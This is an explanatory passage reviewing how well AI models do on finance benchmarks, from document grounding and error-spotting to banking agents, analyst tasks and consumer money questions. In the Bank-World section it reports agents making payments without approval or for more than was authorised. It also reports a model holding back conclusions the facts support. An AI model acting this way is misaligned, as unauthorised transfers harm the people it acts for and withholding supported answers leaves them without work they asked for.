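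These models date from early 2025 or before. The closest results for newer ones come from Google's *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), which includes a general test of whether answers stick to a supplied document. GPT-5 scored 69.6% and Gemini 3 Pro 69.0%, while the older Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2%. The two tests aren't comparable, but newer models still had the problem at the end of 2025.

FailSafeQA is harsher than normal use in some ways. As Kamble and colleagues point out, ordinary software can detect a failed upload before the model sees the question. Without the missing-document cases, DeepSeek-R1's context grounding score rises from 37% to 51% and o3-mini's from 59% to 67%. The robustness score also requires five good answers to the same question, while a user needs only one. The test is too easy in another way, because the researchers paired questions with filings at random. A model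 can spot a filing from an unrelated company more easily than one from the right company but the wrong year.

### Missed figures and planted errors

Even with a clear question and the right documents, a model may find only part of the evidence. *Recognition Is Not Grounding* tests this with excerpts from the 2025 annual reports of 90 companies, a third each in English, French and Greek. In one task, the researchers marked certain figures in excerpts in all three languages and asked models which of four accounting concepts the figures shared. In another, they named the concept, such as revenue, and asked for every matching figure in the same excerpts. On average, about eight of 41 numbers matched.

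Eight general-purpose models picked the right concept 97.3% to 99.4% of the time. But they missed at least one figure in 26.6% to 41.9% of the groups where they had picked the right concept. For example, a model might find this year's revenue but miss last year's, which makes it impossible to calculate growth. Seven of the eight models missed a larger share of figures in Greek than in any other language. The Greek reports came from different companies, though, so language may not be the only reason.

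The models had no tools, and the researchers switched off reasoning for four of the eight. The 41.9% figure is for Qwen3.8-27B, which gave no valid answer to 34% of the search tasks, mostly because it reached its output limit. But Gemini 3.8 Flash, which didn't have this problem, missed at least one figure in 27.7% of the groups with three to six targets and 46.3% of those with seven or more.

The documents may also contain mistakes. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents FinED-Bench, a set of 973 mostly Chinese financial documents with 4,123 planted errors. GPT-4o wrote the errors and five experts checked them. Some errors, such as a date of 30 February, require only general knowledge to spot. Others, such as a company raising equity "through debt financing", require financial knowledge. The hardest, such as a growth rate given as 10.9% in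 the text and 5.7% in a table, require comparing different parts of a document.

GPT-4o had the highest F1 of the models on the main set, 48%, while two second-year finance students averaged 64% on a sample of 100 documents. GPT-4o found more of the errors, 67% compared with 44% to 61% for the students, depending on the kind of error. But only 38% of its flags were correct, while 83% to 85% of theirs were. At those rates, in a document with four errors, it would find nearly three and raise four or five false alarms. One false alarm was "2025", which it flagged as an impossible date in a sentence about a company's report for the first quarter of that year.

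A reviewer who can dismiss a false alarm in seconds might still find GPT-4o useful, so the F1 score may understate its value as an assistant. The scoring is also strict, because a model gets no credit for flagging the right sentence if it names the wrong type of error. But GPT-4o had an advantage because it wrote and screened the errors itself, and it still found only 22% of the calculation errors. The best F1 fell from about 60% on short industry reports to under 17% on the longest documents, such as prospectuses.

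A newer model, GPT-5, found half of the 198 errors in a small English set, and 57% of its flags were correct. Someone who assumed a contract was sound because GPT-5 flagged nothing would often make an error of omission.

### Conversations

Customers rarely give all the relevant facts at once, and some of what they say may be wrong (the section on consumers' money questions covers false premises). *Learning on the Job* (2026) uses 97 banking tasks in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and makes changes in a database. The agent succeeds only if the database ends up in the right state. The best published success rates are about 25% on a single attempt, and only about 40% when the prompt includes the essential documents. Supplying the right pages left few errors on FinanceBench, but these tasks also require the agent to get the facts from the customer and take the right actions.

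*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four recent models on 50 tasks at two simulated banks. In half of the tasks, a simulated manager supplies information, approves payments and sometimes changes the instructions midway. The other half are single requests. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 42.5% of its attempts at the conversations and 55% at the single requests, but Claude Opus 5.5 did slightly better on the conversations, at 44% and 42%. The two halves contain different tasks, so these figures don't isolate the effect of conversation.

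These tasks reveal mistakes that a question-and-answer test would miss. Rupawalla checked the approvals in nine of the conversation tasks. In 41 of the 255 attempts in which a model made a payment, it either had no approval or paid the wrong amount. In one attempt, Gemini 4 Argon read that a revised request was still pending, then transferred $51,800 when the manager had authorised only $43,650. On the single-request tasks, models reached the right main decision in 574 attempts but failed to carry out the required actions in 173 of them.

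### Average accuracy and reliability

Average accuracy doesn't show reliability, which is whether a whole piece of work is right, and whether it is right every time. Suppose an analyst asks a model for a memo with ten figures, and each figure has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that the whole memo is right is:

**0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60, or 60%**

For 95% of memos to be free of errors, each figure would have to be right about 99.5% of the time.

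Errors are often correlated because they have a common cause, such as reading the wrong year's column. Suppose this makes all ten figures wrong in 3% of memos, while the remaining errors are independent and overall accuracy is still 95%. Then about 79% of memos are entirely correct. In the extreme case, where the figures in a memo are either all right or all wrong, 95% of memos are entirely correct and every figure in the other 5% is wrong. All three cases average one wrong figure for every two memos.

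Correlation also affects how easy the errors are to catch. If the figures in each memo are either all right or all wrong, checking any one figure per memo catches every bad memo. If the errors are independent, checking one random figure per memo catches only about one bad memo in eight.

FailSafeQA gives an example of correlated errors. If o3-mini's failures on the five versions of each question had been independent, it would have answered all five acceptably for about 77% of the questions. It did this for 90%, so its failures were mostly on the same questions.

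### Repeated runs

Models can give different answers to the same prompt, so researchers run tasks several times. Rupawalla gave each model eight attempts at each task. These are the results for the 25 single-request tasks.

| Model | Attempts passed | Tasks passed every time | Tasks passed sometimes | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55.0% | 8 | 12 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.0% | 6 | 11 | 8 |
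| Gemini 4 Argon | 38.5% | 0 | 19 | 6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 34.0% | 1 | 19 | 5 |

Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon have similar averages, and with only 25 tasks the gap between them could be chance. But Opus passed six tasks on all eight attempts, while Gemini passed no task that consistently. If their true averages are the same, a bank would see as many failures from either model, but more of Opus's failures would be on tasks that the bank could learn not to delegate. Even eight passes out of eight are limited evidence, because they are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 69%.

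Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, found a similar pattern on 507 business tasks, including some in car insurance and at an online bank. The simulated users reveal some facts only when asked. Claude Opus 5 passed 66.5% of its attempts and 47.5% of the tasks on all 20 attempts. Qwen3.8-27B passed 51.7% of its attempts but only 10.9% of the tasks on all 20. It passed 89.4% of the tasks at least once, so retrying could help a lot, but only if somebody can tell which attempt succeeded.

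Simpler tasks give steadier results. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) asked a model for 6,075 forecasts three times each, and differences between repeated answers accounted for only about 4% of the total variation. In *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026), asking the same question twice moved the recommended share of stocks by 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points on average, while changing only the client's answer about risk moved it by 10.5 to 16.3 points. *QuantEval* (2026) reports that average scores on finance questions varied by less than half a point across three runs. Individual answers could still vary more than those averages suggest, since a model could score 80% each time and get different questions wrong.

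Consistency also depends on the type of model and task. In *LLM Output Drift* (2025), two small models gave fully consistent output with random word choice turned off, while the much larger GPT-OSS-120B was consistent only 12.5% of the time. Database queries stayed consistent even with a little randomness, but answers based on retrieved documents varied.

Consistent answers can still be wrong. One of Rupawalla's tasks was to divide $40,000 among three partners. Gemini got the split wrong in all eight attempts and Grok in seven, and all 15 failures produced identical payments, probably because both models left out a $275 debt owed to the partnership. Comparing repeated runs would not have exposed Gemini's mistake, and comparing Gemini with Grok would usually have missed it too. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) makes the same point about agreement-based checks in general.

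Matching decisions can also rest on different evidence. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times each on 100 invented cases, such as whether to dismiss, investigate or escalate a suspicious transaction. On average, 94% to 95% of the runs gave the most common decision for their case, but only 45% to 52% followed the most common sequence of tool calls, inputs and results. In one case, Sonnet 5 looked up earlier fixes in all three runs. Its search phrase found nothing in one run and a record of 50 similar cases in the other two, but it made the same decision each time. Different routes may be harmless, and agreement is more likely when there are only three possible decisions. An auditor would still want to know that one decision lacked evidence the others had.

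### Answering more and being wrong more

A model can avoid some errors by declining to answer when it is unsure, which researchers call abstention. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a declined question earns none, and a wrong answer loses a set number of points, called the penalty. Whether abstention improves the model's score depends on the size of the penalty. The table shows results for three invented models on 100 questions.

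| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80 | 60 | −120 |
| Declines when unsure | 70 | 5 | 25 | 70 | 65 | 20 |
| Declines most questions | 40 | 1 | 59 | 40 | 39 | 30 |

Each model wins under one of the rules. Plain accuracy has no penalty, so it favours the model that answers everything. If a model has a probability *p* of being right and the penalty is *k*, its expected gain from answering is *p* − *k*(1 − *p*). It should therefore answer only when:

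**p > k / (1 + k)**

With a penalty of 1, the threshold is 50%. With a penalty of 10, it is about 91%.

The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on how often users act on it, as well as on the cost of the error. Suppose a right answer is worth $10 and a wrong one costs $200 if somebody acts on it. If users act on half of the wrong answers, the expected cost of a wrong answer is $100 and the penalty should be 10. If they check carefully and act on only one in 20, the expected cost is $10 and the penalty should be 1. So a model for analysts who verify every figure can reasonably answer questions that a model for the general public should decline.

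Some automatic measures penalize a model for admitting that it lacks information. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) describes a small test of a standard metric that checks whether the supplied text supports each statement in an answer. The metric counted "I don't have that information" as unsupported because the text contains no such statement. The metric works as intended, since it is meant to measure whether an answer stays within the text. But a developer who used it to train a model for incomplete documents could discourage honest refusals.

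Many of these tests allow only one attempt, while a real user can rephrase the question or upload another document. A refusal is therefore less serious in practice than it appears in the table, especially when a spelling mistake or the wrong file caused it. The chance to retry helps much less when the model gives a confident wrong answer, because the user has no obvious reason to try again.

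## Tests built from the work of financial analysts

Like simulated bank customers, tasks modelled on a junior analyst's work make a test less tidy. The analyst gets a question without the document that answers it and has to find the source, choose the right figures, do the calculation and write up the result. Vals AI, a company that tests language models, has been making its Finance Agent Benchmark more like this work since Bigeard and colleagues published the first version in 2025. Other companies have built tests around research reports, spreadsheets and accounting systems, and some include their own product among those tested.

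### How Finance Agent v2 works

Vals AI's *Finance Agent* describes version 2 of the benchmark, which has 927 questions reviewed by experts. Vals AI publishes 27 of them, licenses 450 to developers and keeps 450 secret. Only the secret questions count towards the published scores, so a model is unlikely to have memorised the answers. The questions are meant to suit an investment banking analyst in their second or third year. One asks whether Home Depot or Lowe's holds more days' worth of inventory, and by how many days. Another asks how Sun Communities' share price reacted to the sale of its marinas, and how the reaction relates to the company's plans for the money.

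The harness gives the model six tools: the four search and reading tools from the first version, a calculator and a record of past share prices. The model has two hours per question and scores zero if it runs out of time. None of the ten leading models in October 2026 averaged more than 25 minutes per question.

Claude Opus 4.7 took 12 turns to answer a question about a company's value. It fetched market data and two filings, extracted the relevant figures, and ran batches of calculations to forecast the company's cash flows and convert them into a present value. GPT-5.4 Nano, a much smaller model, took 34 turns, most of them single calculations. Its results were close but outside the permitted margin, so it failed most of the checks.

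Each model answers every question three times, and its score is the average. A jury of three models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, grades the answers.

### Dealbreakers

Every question has a rubric of weighted checks. Some checks are dealbreakers, which cover facts or numbers that a satisfactory answer can't do without. An answer that fails a dealbreaker scores zero, however good the rest of it is. For all other answers:

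**partial credit = sum of (weight × score on each check) / sum of the weights**

Vals AI also reports an all-pass score, which is 100% for an answer that passes every check and zero for any other.

In an invented example, a company buys a competitor for $2,000 million and takes over its debts of $400 million. The competitor earned $300 million last year before interest, tax and depreciation. The model has to work out what multiple of those earnings the buyer paid. The debts are part of the price, so the answer is 2,400 / 300, or 8.0. In its third run, the model leaves out the debts and gets 6.7.

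| Check | Weight | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The multiple is 8.0 (dealbreaker) | 5 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| The full price is $2,400 million | 2 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Earnings are $300 million | 2 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Mentions that earnings exclude a one-off legal cost | 1 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| **Partial credit** | | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| **All-pass** | | 100% | 0% | 0% |

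The model averages 63% on this question with partial credit and 33% all-pass. Without the dealbreaker rule, the third run would have earned 30%. Zero seems a more accurate score, because a buyer who relied on that answer would underestimate what competitors sell for.

Under this rule, a model scores zero whether it gives a wrong figure or reports that it couldn't find the figure. In its release notes, Vals AI reports that GPT-6.1 Terra does badly on legal and tax questions because it often won't commit to a conclusion that the facts support. It is fair to take away credit for that. But every question in Finance Agent v2 is supposed to have an answer, so the test can't reward a model for declining to answer when the evidence is missing.

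### A question about Centene's rebates

Vals AI publishes one question with a model's full answer, which the jury scored 100%. The question is whether the health insurer Centene had to pay policyholders a rebate in 2020 or 2025. If it didn't, the model must say in which year it came closer to owing one, and give the medical loss ratio, the share of premiums an insurer spends on care, for both years. American rules require insurers to spend at least 80% or 85% of premiums on care, depending on the type of plan, and to pay customers a rebate if they spend less.

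The model divided Centene's medical costs by its premiums and got 86.2% for 2020 and 91.9% for 2025. Both are above 85%, so it answered that Centene owed no rebate on a company-wide basis and came closer to owing one in 2020.

But the minimum applies to individual plans and states, not to the company as a whole. The model mentioned this in a note and said that Centene had recorded liabilities of $238 million at the end of 2020 and $294 million at the end of 2025 for plans below the minimum. Some customers were therefore probably due a rebate in both years, so "yes" is at least as good an answer as "no". The comparison of the two years also depends on the measure, since the liability was larger in 2025 in dollars but larger in 2020 as a share of premiums (0.24% against 0.17%).

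Vals AI describes the task as comparing the ratio with the threshold, which suggests that the correct answer under the rubric is "no". An answer that began "Yes, on some of its plans" would then probably fail that check. If the check is a dealbreaker, the answer would score zero even with both ratios right. The model in the example got full marks because it gave the company-wide answer first and put the facts that complicated it in a note.

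This one question doesn't show how common the problem is. But Vals AI requires each question to have a single answer with no room for competing interpretations, and it chose this one as an example. Dealbreakers make the problem worse, because a model can lose credit for the whole question, instead of one check, over a disputed reading.

### Scores from 2025 to November 2026

The Finance Agent benchmark has had four versions. Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1* gives the results for May 2026, and its *Finance Agent Leaderboard and Methodology* gives those for version 2.1, which replaced version 2 in autumn 2026.

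| Version | Date of results | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2025 | o3 | 46.8% |
| 1.1 | 4 May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 64.4% |
| 2 | 29 October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 65.4% |
| 2.1 | 19 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 69.5% |

Scores barely rose between May and October, even though models improved, because version 2 is much harder. Opus 4.7 scored 64.4% on version 1.1 but only 51.5% on version 2, where Gemini 4 Argon scored 14 points higher. Models also improved quickly on version 2. The top score was 60.6% at the end of August, according to AllMind's *AI Financial Research Benchmarks*, a vendor's guide for buyers, and had risen by almost five points two months later.

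The same model scores higher on version 2.1 than on version 2. Claude Opus 5.5 got 58.6% on version 2 and 67.9% on version 2.1. Its rank also rose from 11th, seven points behind Gemini 4 Argon, to third, ahead of Gemini 4 Argon. If a buyer compared one model's October score with another's November score, the difference would mostly come from the change in the test.

Small gaps between models' scores on the same version don't mean much. With 450 questions, the margin of error on a score can be as large as 4.4 points. The models in second to 16th place on version 2 are within about four points of each other, though their costs range from $0.10 to $9.03 per question. Because the models answer the same questions, comparing two of them directly is somewhat more precise than this margin suggests.

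The best all-pass score on version 2 was 55.8%. If Gemini 4 Argon got that score as well as the 65.4%, we can estimate how often it failed a dealbreaker. Perfect answers account for 55.8 of its 65.4 points, and partly correct answers for the other 9.6. If the partly correct answers earned between 50% and 90% of the credit on average, they made up 11% to 19% of all answers. The remaining 25% to 34% scored zero, so the best model on this version probably got an essential fact wrong, or left it out, in at least a quarter of its answers.

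Scores also varied widely by type of work, which the average doesn't show. The top scores in each category were 84.8% on analysing earnings and 81.8% on general calculations, but only 49.8% on precedents (the prices paid in earlier takeovers) and 34.5% on financial modelling. Models may have lost some credit in financial modelling because of strict margins of error, as with GPT-5.4 Nano's near misses. A valuation also depends on assumptions about growth and interest rates, and competent analysts can choose different ones.

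### FrontierFinance and the effect of the harness

Samaya AI sells an AI system to investment professionals. In August 2026, its researchers Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues published a benchmark called *FrontierFinance*, which is unrelated to Krumdick and colleagues' spreadsheet benchmark of the same name. It has 220 questions and 11,543 checks, or about 52 per question. The easiest questions ask for a single fact, such as how many people US Steel employs. One of the hardest, with 300 checks, asks for a list of biotech companies worth over $10 billion with late-stage trial results due in 2025, ranked by how much analysts disagree about their share prices, and an analysis of trading in the top-ranked company.

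A jury of the same three models that Vals AI uses decides by majority vote whether an answer passes each check, and the score is the average share of checks passed. No check is a dealbreaker, so an analyst's report that gets the main figure wrong but passes 40 of 52 checks scores 77%. Finance Agent v2 would probably give it zero. The formula does not deduct points for false statements that no check covers.

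Samaya's own system came first with 56.0%. The best general model, Claude Fable 5, scored 49.2% in a version of the Vals AI harness. Every system did poorly on finding investment ideas (best score 33%) and on researching whole industries or economies (best score 39%). Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues acknowledge that two analysts could give different but equally good answers to some of these questions, so not all lost points reflect mistakes.

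The researchers ran three models in two harnesses, one with only a web search and one with the six Vals AI tools.

| Model | Web search only | Six tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.0% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.7% | 43.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.7% | 30.5% |

GPT-5.5's score more than doubled, while Gemini's didn't change. Samaya's researchers conclude that the harness matters more than the model, but the evidence is mixed. Within the six-tool harness, the nine models range from 30.5% to 49.2%, a spread larger than Opus 4.8's gain from better tools. The safer conclusion is that both matter, and that a model's score in one harness is a poor guide to its score in another. A bank that buys a model and connects it only to a web search may get much worse results than those on the leaderboard.

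Samaya's lead over Fable 5 can't settle the question, because its system differs in several ways at once, including the company's own models, tools and index of financial data. The company also had an advantage because its engineers could work with thousands of questions like those in the test. Its experts wrote over 4,500 questions, published 220 and kept the rest, partly for internal development. On the checks the experts marked as essential, the lead shrinks from 6.8 points to 4.1.

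The time limit may also have affected the ranking. Samaya stopped each system's research after five minutes or 200 tool calls, while Vals AI allows two hours. On Vals AI's version 2 questions, which Samaya's researchers rate as easier than their own, Fable 5 took ten minutes on average and GPT-5.6 Sol took 19. Samaya's own system had the same limit but was designed for speed. Samaya also reports that its system costs $1.81 per question, compared with $4.06 for Fable 5. These figures cover the language model but not the building and maintenance of the data index.

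Such advantages don't make the result false, and the questions and grading code are public, so other researchers can test rival systems on them. But Samaya AI (2026) also used the benchmark as marketing material, announcing it in a press release and saying in the headline that its system outperforms Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Spreadsheets with sound formulas and wrong numbers

Analysts also build spreadsheets, in which one wrong entry can spoil hundreds of other cells. Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* gives an agent a business scenario and source files and asks for a complete workbook. Each task would take an expert at least five hours. In one half of the test, the agent fills in a template, and a program compares each cell with the expert's version. In the other half, the agent builds the workbook from scratch, and its work is graded with a rubric that covers the numbers, formulas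 and presentation.

Claude Fable 5.1 came first in October 2026 with 76.7%. On the half of the test without a template, it passed 89% of the formula checks and 81% of the presentation checks, but only 64% of the number checks. Nearly all the other models had the same pattern. A formula passes if it refers to the right cells, even when one of those cells contains a wrong number.

If an agent enters 5% for sales growth when the source file has 4%, its forecasts of sales, profit and company value will all be wrong, even if every later formula is correct. One such error can cause many checks to fail, so a 36% failure rate on numbers doesn't mean that the agent made a separate mistake in each failed cell. The error is easy to fix once found, but a reviewer has to check the source files to find it, because there will be little wrong with the formulas or layout.

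The best models scored about 87% on summaries of a company's data and about 70% on valuations and buyouts, where each step depends on the one before. Claude Fable 5.2 has the top score, 77.4%, on version 1.1 of the test, which uses a new judge.

The problem of wrong inputs also appears in longer projects. *DeepFinance* (Sonwalkar, 2026) has 21 tasks from private equity and investment banking that take a professional 27 hours on average. Each comes with about 19 files, some of which conflict. Models often calculated correctly from the wrong inputs, or found evidence that should have changed the decision but didn't act on it. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting 57.6% of the criteria, though the top four set-ups were too close to rank. On Finance Agent v2, it scored 53.5% and came 34th. The two tests use different tasks and harnesses, so neither rank is a general measure of the model's ability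 in finance.

### Company finance systems

Most of these benchmarks concern investors and dealmakers, but in *FORCE-Bench*, Pauli, Panda and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft also test the work of finance departments, such as tracking who owes the company money. Of their 251 questions, 100 are about the accounts of an invented company, kept in Microsoft's accounting software. One asks how much a customer called Birch Company owed on 2 March 2026. Another 126 are about the performance of listed companies, and 25 ask for a company profile.

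An LLM judge scores the answers on up to eight qualities, including citations, clarity, depth and whether the sources support the claims. It scores accuracy only for the 100 questions about the invented company, because the accounting system contains one correct balance. The researchers don't use a single answer key for listed companies, because figures such as the price-to-earnings ratio vary with the definition. This avoids unfair keys but leaves 60% of the questions without a direct test of whether the answer is right. A response could faithfully cite a source that is wrong or out of date, although a separate score for recency should catch some of these cases.

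Pauli and colleagues find that Microsoft's finance agent is more reliable than general-purpose agents when all of them have the same tools and limited time. Microsoft also wrote the questions and the rubric and supplied the accounting software. It has released the data and code, so outsiders can check how much of the agent's lead depends on those choices.

### How human analysts compare

Vals AI's first benchmark has no accuracy score for people because its experts' answers became the answer key. The experts took 16.8 minutes per question at a cost of $25.66, compared with 3.1 minutes and $3.79 for o3. People scored 82.8% on Spörer's questions about annual reports, which suggests that real analysts make mistakes too. A model that scores 65% on Finance Agent v2 may therefore be closer to a typical analyst than 35 points below a perfect score would suggest, but measuring the gap would require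 a human score on the same questions.

Krumdick and colleagues compared people with models on ten of their spreadsheet tasks. Experts used the same rubric to grade work by other experts, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

| | Human experts | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 77.2% | 70.9% | 61.8% |
| Average time | 18.3 hours | 1.0 hour | 0.7 hours |
| Spreadsheets quicker to rebuild than to repair | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

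The people were clearly better than Opus 4.6, but their six-point lead over GPT-5.4 could be due to chance, because there were only ten tasks. GPT-5.4 scored higher on three of them, and almost half of the lead comes from one task, a forecast for the technology company Rackspace.

Both models date from early 2026 or before. On the Excel Modeling Benchmark, Claude Opus 4.7, which is slightly newer than Opus 4.6, scored 63.7%, and Fable 5.1 scored 76.7%. If the improvement carries over to the tasks of Krumdick and colleagues, the best current models may match the experts' average of 77.2% on those tasks. The two tests have different rubrics, though, so Fable 5.1's score isn't evidence that it equals the experts.

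Deep FinResearch Bench compares research reports by professional analysts with reports by AI. According to AllMind, the analysts' reports scored 2.84 on a four-point quality scale and the AI reports scored 2.31.

### Clients, private records and review

Finance Agent v2 asks questions about listed companies that have the same correct answer for everyone, so a model can pass every check without being tested on personal advice. For example, a model may correctly judge whether a share is cheap compared with its competitors, but whether someone two years from retirement should own it depends on that person's savings, debts and other income. In many countries, an adviser has a legal duty to check that a recommendation suits the client. Samaya's benchmark also leaves out forecasts, which makes grading fairer but excludes much of what investors want to know.

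Private data are mostly missing from these tests too. Samaya's experts made sure that public sources contain the evidence for every check. FORCE-Bench includes internal records, but they belong to an invented company. A real firm may have two entries for one customer, invoices in somebody's inbox, and files the agent isn't allowed to open.

Finally, the published times and costs leave out the person who checks the work. Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *BigFinanceBench*, argue that a financial answer is useful for a decision only if another analyst can audit it, including the source, the period, the definitions and the assumptions. This takes time. If a reviewer finds every flawed answer and redoes it from scratch, then:

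**time saved per question = share fully correct × time to answer by hand − time to check**

Experts needed a median of 20 minutes for the easiest quarter of the public questions in Finance Agent v2 and 60 minutes for the hardest quarter, according to Samaya's researchers. If a question takes an analyst 40 minutes by hand, a model that gets 55.8% of its answers fully correct saves about 22 minutes on average, minus the time spent checking the answer. If checking takes 25 minutes, the analyst would be quicker without the model. This estimate is somewhat pessimistic because it assumes the analyst redoes every flawed answer from scratch, when many need only a small repair.

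Longer tasks leave more time for review. The experts in the study by Krumdick and colleagues took a little over 2.5 hours per task to grade the spreadsheets. If a reviewer spent 2.5 hours on each of GPT-5.4's drafts and rebuilt the two bad ones, the average would be about six hours per spreadsheet, before repairs to the other eight. With Opus 4.6, which produced six bad ones, it would be 13.5 hours before repairs. Both are less than the 18.3 hours the experts needed to build a spreadsheet themselves. But the time saved depends on the reviewer noticing which drafts are bad. The graders had a detailed rubric, which a reviewer at work usually won't have.

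## How accurately chatbots answer consumers' money questions

Most of the analysts' questions have a single answer, but the answer to "How much can I pay into my pension?" depends on the country, the tax year, and the person's income and past contributions. People often leave some of these out when they ask. Whether they should pay in at all depends on their goals. Somebody about to buy a house, for example, may need the money before they retire.

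Rules also change, while old web pages stay online. In 2026 Which?, a British consumer organisation, asked chatbots how to calculate capital gains tax. Microsoft's Copilot and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, gave rates that hadn't applied since October 2024. The testers also asked about travel insurance for existing medical conditions without saying they were in the UK. ChatGPT and Gemini answered that insurers look back over the last 60 to 180 days, but UK insurers generally want to know about at least the last two to five years. A British traveller who relied on that answer could fail to declare a condition and lose their cover.

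Chatbots often ask for missing facts. When the testers asked how much they could borrow for a mortgage, ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity asked for both salary and deposit, while the two Google tools at first asked only for salary. Josh Wilson, who ran the test, told Rowe in *Can AI replace financial advice?* that he thought the chatbots were good at asking such questions but still struggled more when the answer depended on personal details. For instance, they could explain how equity release works, but choosing a type for a particular homeowner is much harder.

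### Two tests by Which?

Which? ran an earlier, broader test in September 2025 and published the results that November. Researchers put 40 common questions about money, law, health, consumer rights and travel to six AI tools, using a clean browser each time. Experts, including staff from the organisation's money and legal helplines, marked each answer for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility, which includes warning people to see a professional. They marked 228 answers rather than 240 because AI Overviews appeared for only 28 of the 40 questions.

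The 2026 test put 15 questions, all about money, to free versions of five tools. The experts again used five criteria, each worth 20 marks out of 100.

| Tool | 2025 score, four topics | 2026 score, money only | 2026 marks for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 71% | 60% | 58% |
| AI Overviews | 70% | 63% | 61% |
| Gemini | 69% | 68% | 67% |
| Copilot | 68% | 66% | 66% |
| ChatGPT | 64% | 60% | 58% |
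| Meta AI | 55% | Not tested | Not tested |

These scores are average marks, so a score of 60% doesn't mean that 60% of the answers were right. In the 2026 test, an answer could in principle get no marks for accuracy and still score 80%. Perplexity came last largely because it got only 47% for ethical responsibility. Without that criterion, it would be slightly ahead of ChatGPT.

Google objected that 15 questions are too few to be representative. That is a good reason to ignore the ranking, but not the errors. When the testers asked for the best savings rates, ChatGPT recommended a product that didn't exist, Copilot quoted inaccurate rates, and the other three tools missed the best ones. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT gave different results in its own tests with web search switched on. A writer for Which? also asked ChatGPT the same savings question on several occasions and got different information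 each time.

Which? also has an interest in the result, since it sells its own money guidance and its journalists marked the answers. Wilson defends the test by arguing that even if only one user in 10 or 20 gets an answer like the bad ones, many people could be harmed. This is fair, but asking each question only once can't show whether the true rate is one in 20 or one in two.

### A wrong allowance in the question

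One question in the 2025 test contained a deliberate mistake: "How should I invest my £25k annual ISA allowance?" An ISA is a British account in which savings and investments grow tax-free, and the most a person could pay in each year was £20,000. Because the question assumes a wrong limit, a chatbot can answer it as asked and still give harmful advice.

A good answer has to correct the limit from £25,000 to £20,000, explain how to invest that amount, and suggest what to do with the other £5,000. In *Can you trust AI?*, Laughlin reports that Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected the limit, and that Meta AI and Perplexity also suggested options for the £5,000. ChatGPT and Copilot missed the mistake and advised on investing the full £25,000, which could lead someone to break the tax authority's rules.

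The ISA limit is easy to find online, so ChatGPT and Copilot would probably have got it right if the testers had asked for it directly. They more likely went wrong because they didn't check the user's claim. A benchmark made only of direct questions would miss this weakness. Overall scores don't predict it well, since Meta AI came last in the test but handled this question better than Copilot, which scored 13 points more. But each of the four topics had only one question with a planted mistake or garbled wording, so the test can't show how often chatbots accept a false premise.

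This error would probably cost the saver little. If the extra £5,000 earned 4% interest, a basic-rate taxpayer would owe at most £40 a year in tax on that interest, and would also have to sort out the account. Mistakes about pensions can cost far more.

### What counts as a failure in Saturn's test

Saturn, a British company that sells AI software to financial advice firms, put 121 questions about pensions, tax, debt and savings to 18 models for *Artificial Authority* (2026), and reports that they made mistakes 57% of the time. According to *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026), Saturn asked each question five times and assessed more than 10,000 answers, and the 57% figure excludes one model that its developer had retired.

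| Answers | Share that failed |
|---|---|
| All 17 current models | 57% |
| Easy questions, with no calculation | 46% |
| Hard questions, with several tax rules and exact figures | 88% |
| Paid models | 49% |
| Free models | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5 with reasoning, the best model | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 with reasoning, hard questions only | 67% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, the worst free model | 82% |

Some models failed 99% of the hard questions, according to Professional Adviser's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (2026).

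An answer passed only if it contained every figure, rule, warning and deadline that Saturn required. Like the all-pass score in Finance Agent v2, this standard makes long answers much harder to pass. If a model has an independent 92% chance of including each required item, it passes 43% of questions that require ten items but only 12% of those that require 25. These item counts are invented, but they show how a model could score much lower on hard questions even if it is just as likely to include each required item.

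More than half of the failures were omissions, so "wrong 57% of the time" is a misleading summary of the test. An omitted figure, limit or deadline caused 18.4% of the failures, and another 37.1% were incomplete in some other way. Together, these incomplete answers make up about 32% of all answers. Invented rules caused 6.1% of the failures (about 3.5% of all answers), and outdated rules caused 2.3% (a little over 1% of all answers). If Saturn had passed every incomplete answer, the models would have scored about 75% instead of 43%, but that would be too generous, because leaving out a deadline can do as much damage as getting it wrong.

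Some of the errors were serious. *Your AI Advisor Is Wrong 57% of the Time* (Chen, 2026) describes pension advice from Claude Haiku 4.5 that could have led to a £17,500 tax charge. A Gemini model wrongly told a borrower that a break from mortgage payments wouldn't affect their credit score. A Claude model cited a nonexistent student loan exemption for graduates who move abroad.

The 57% is also an average that counts each model equally. It isn't the failure rate a typical user would experience, because some models have far more users than others. The average also depends on Saturn's choice of questions and required items.

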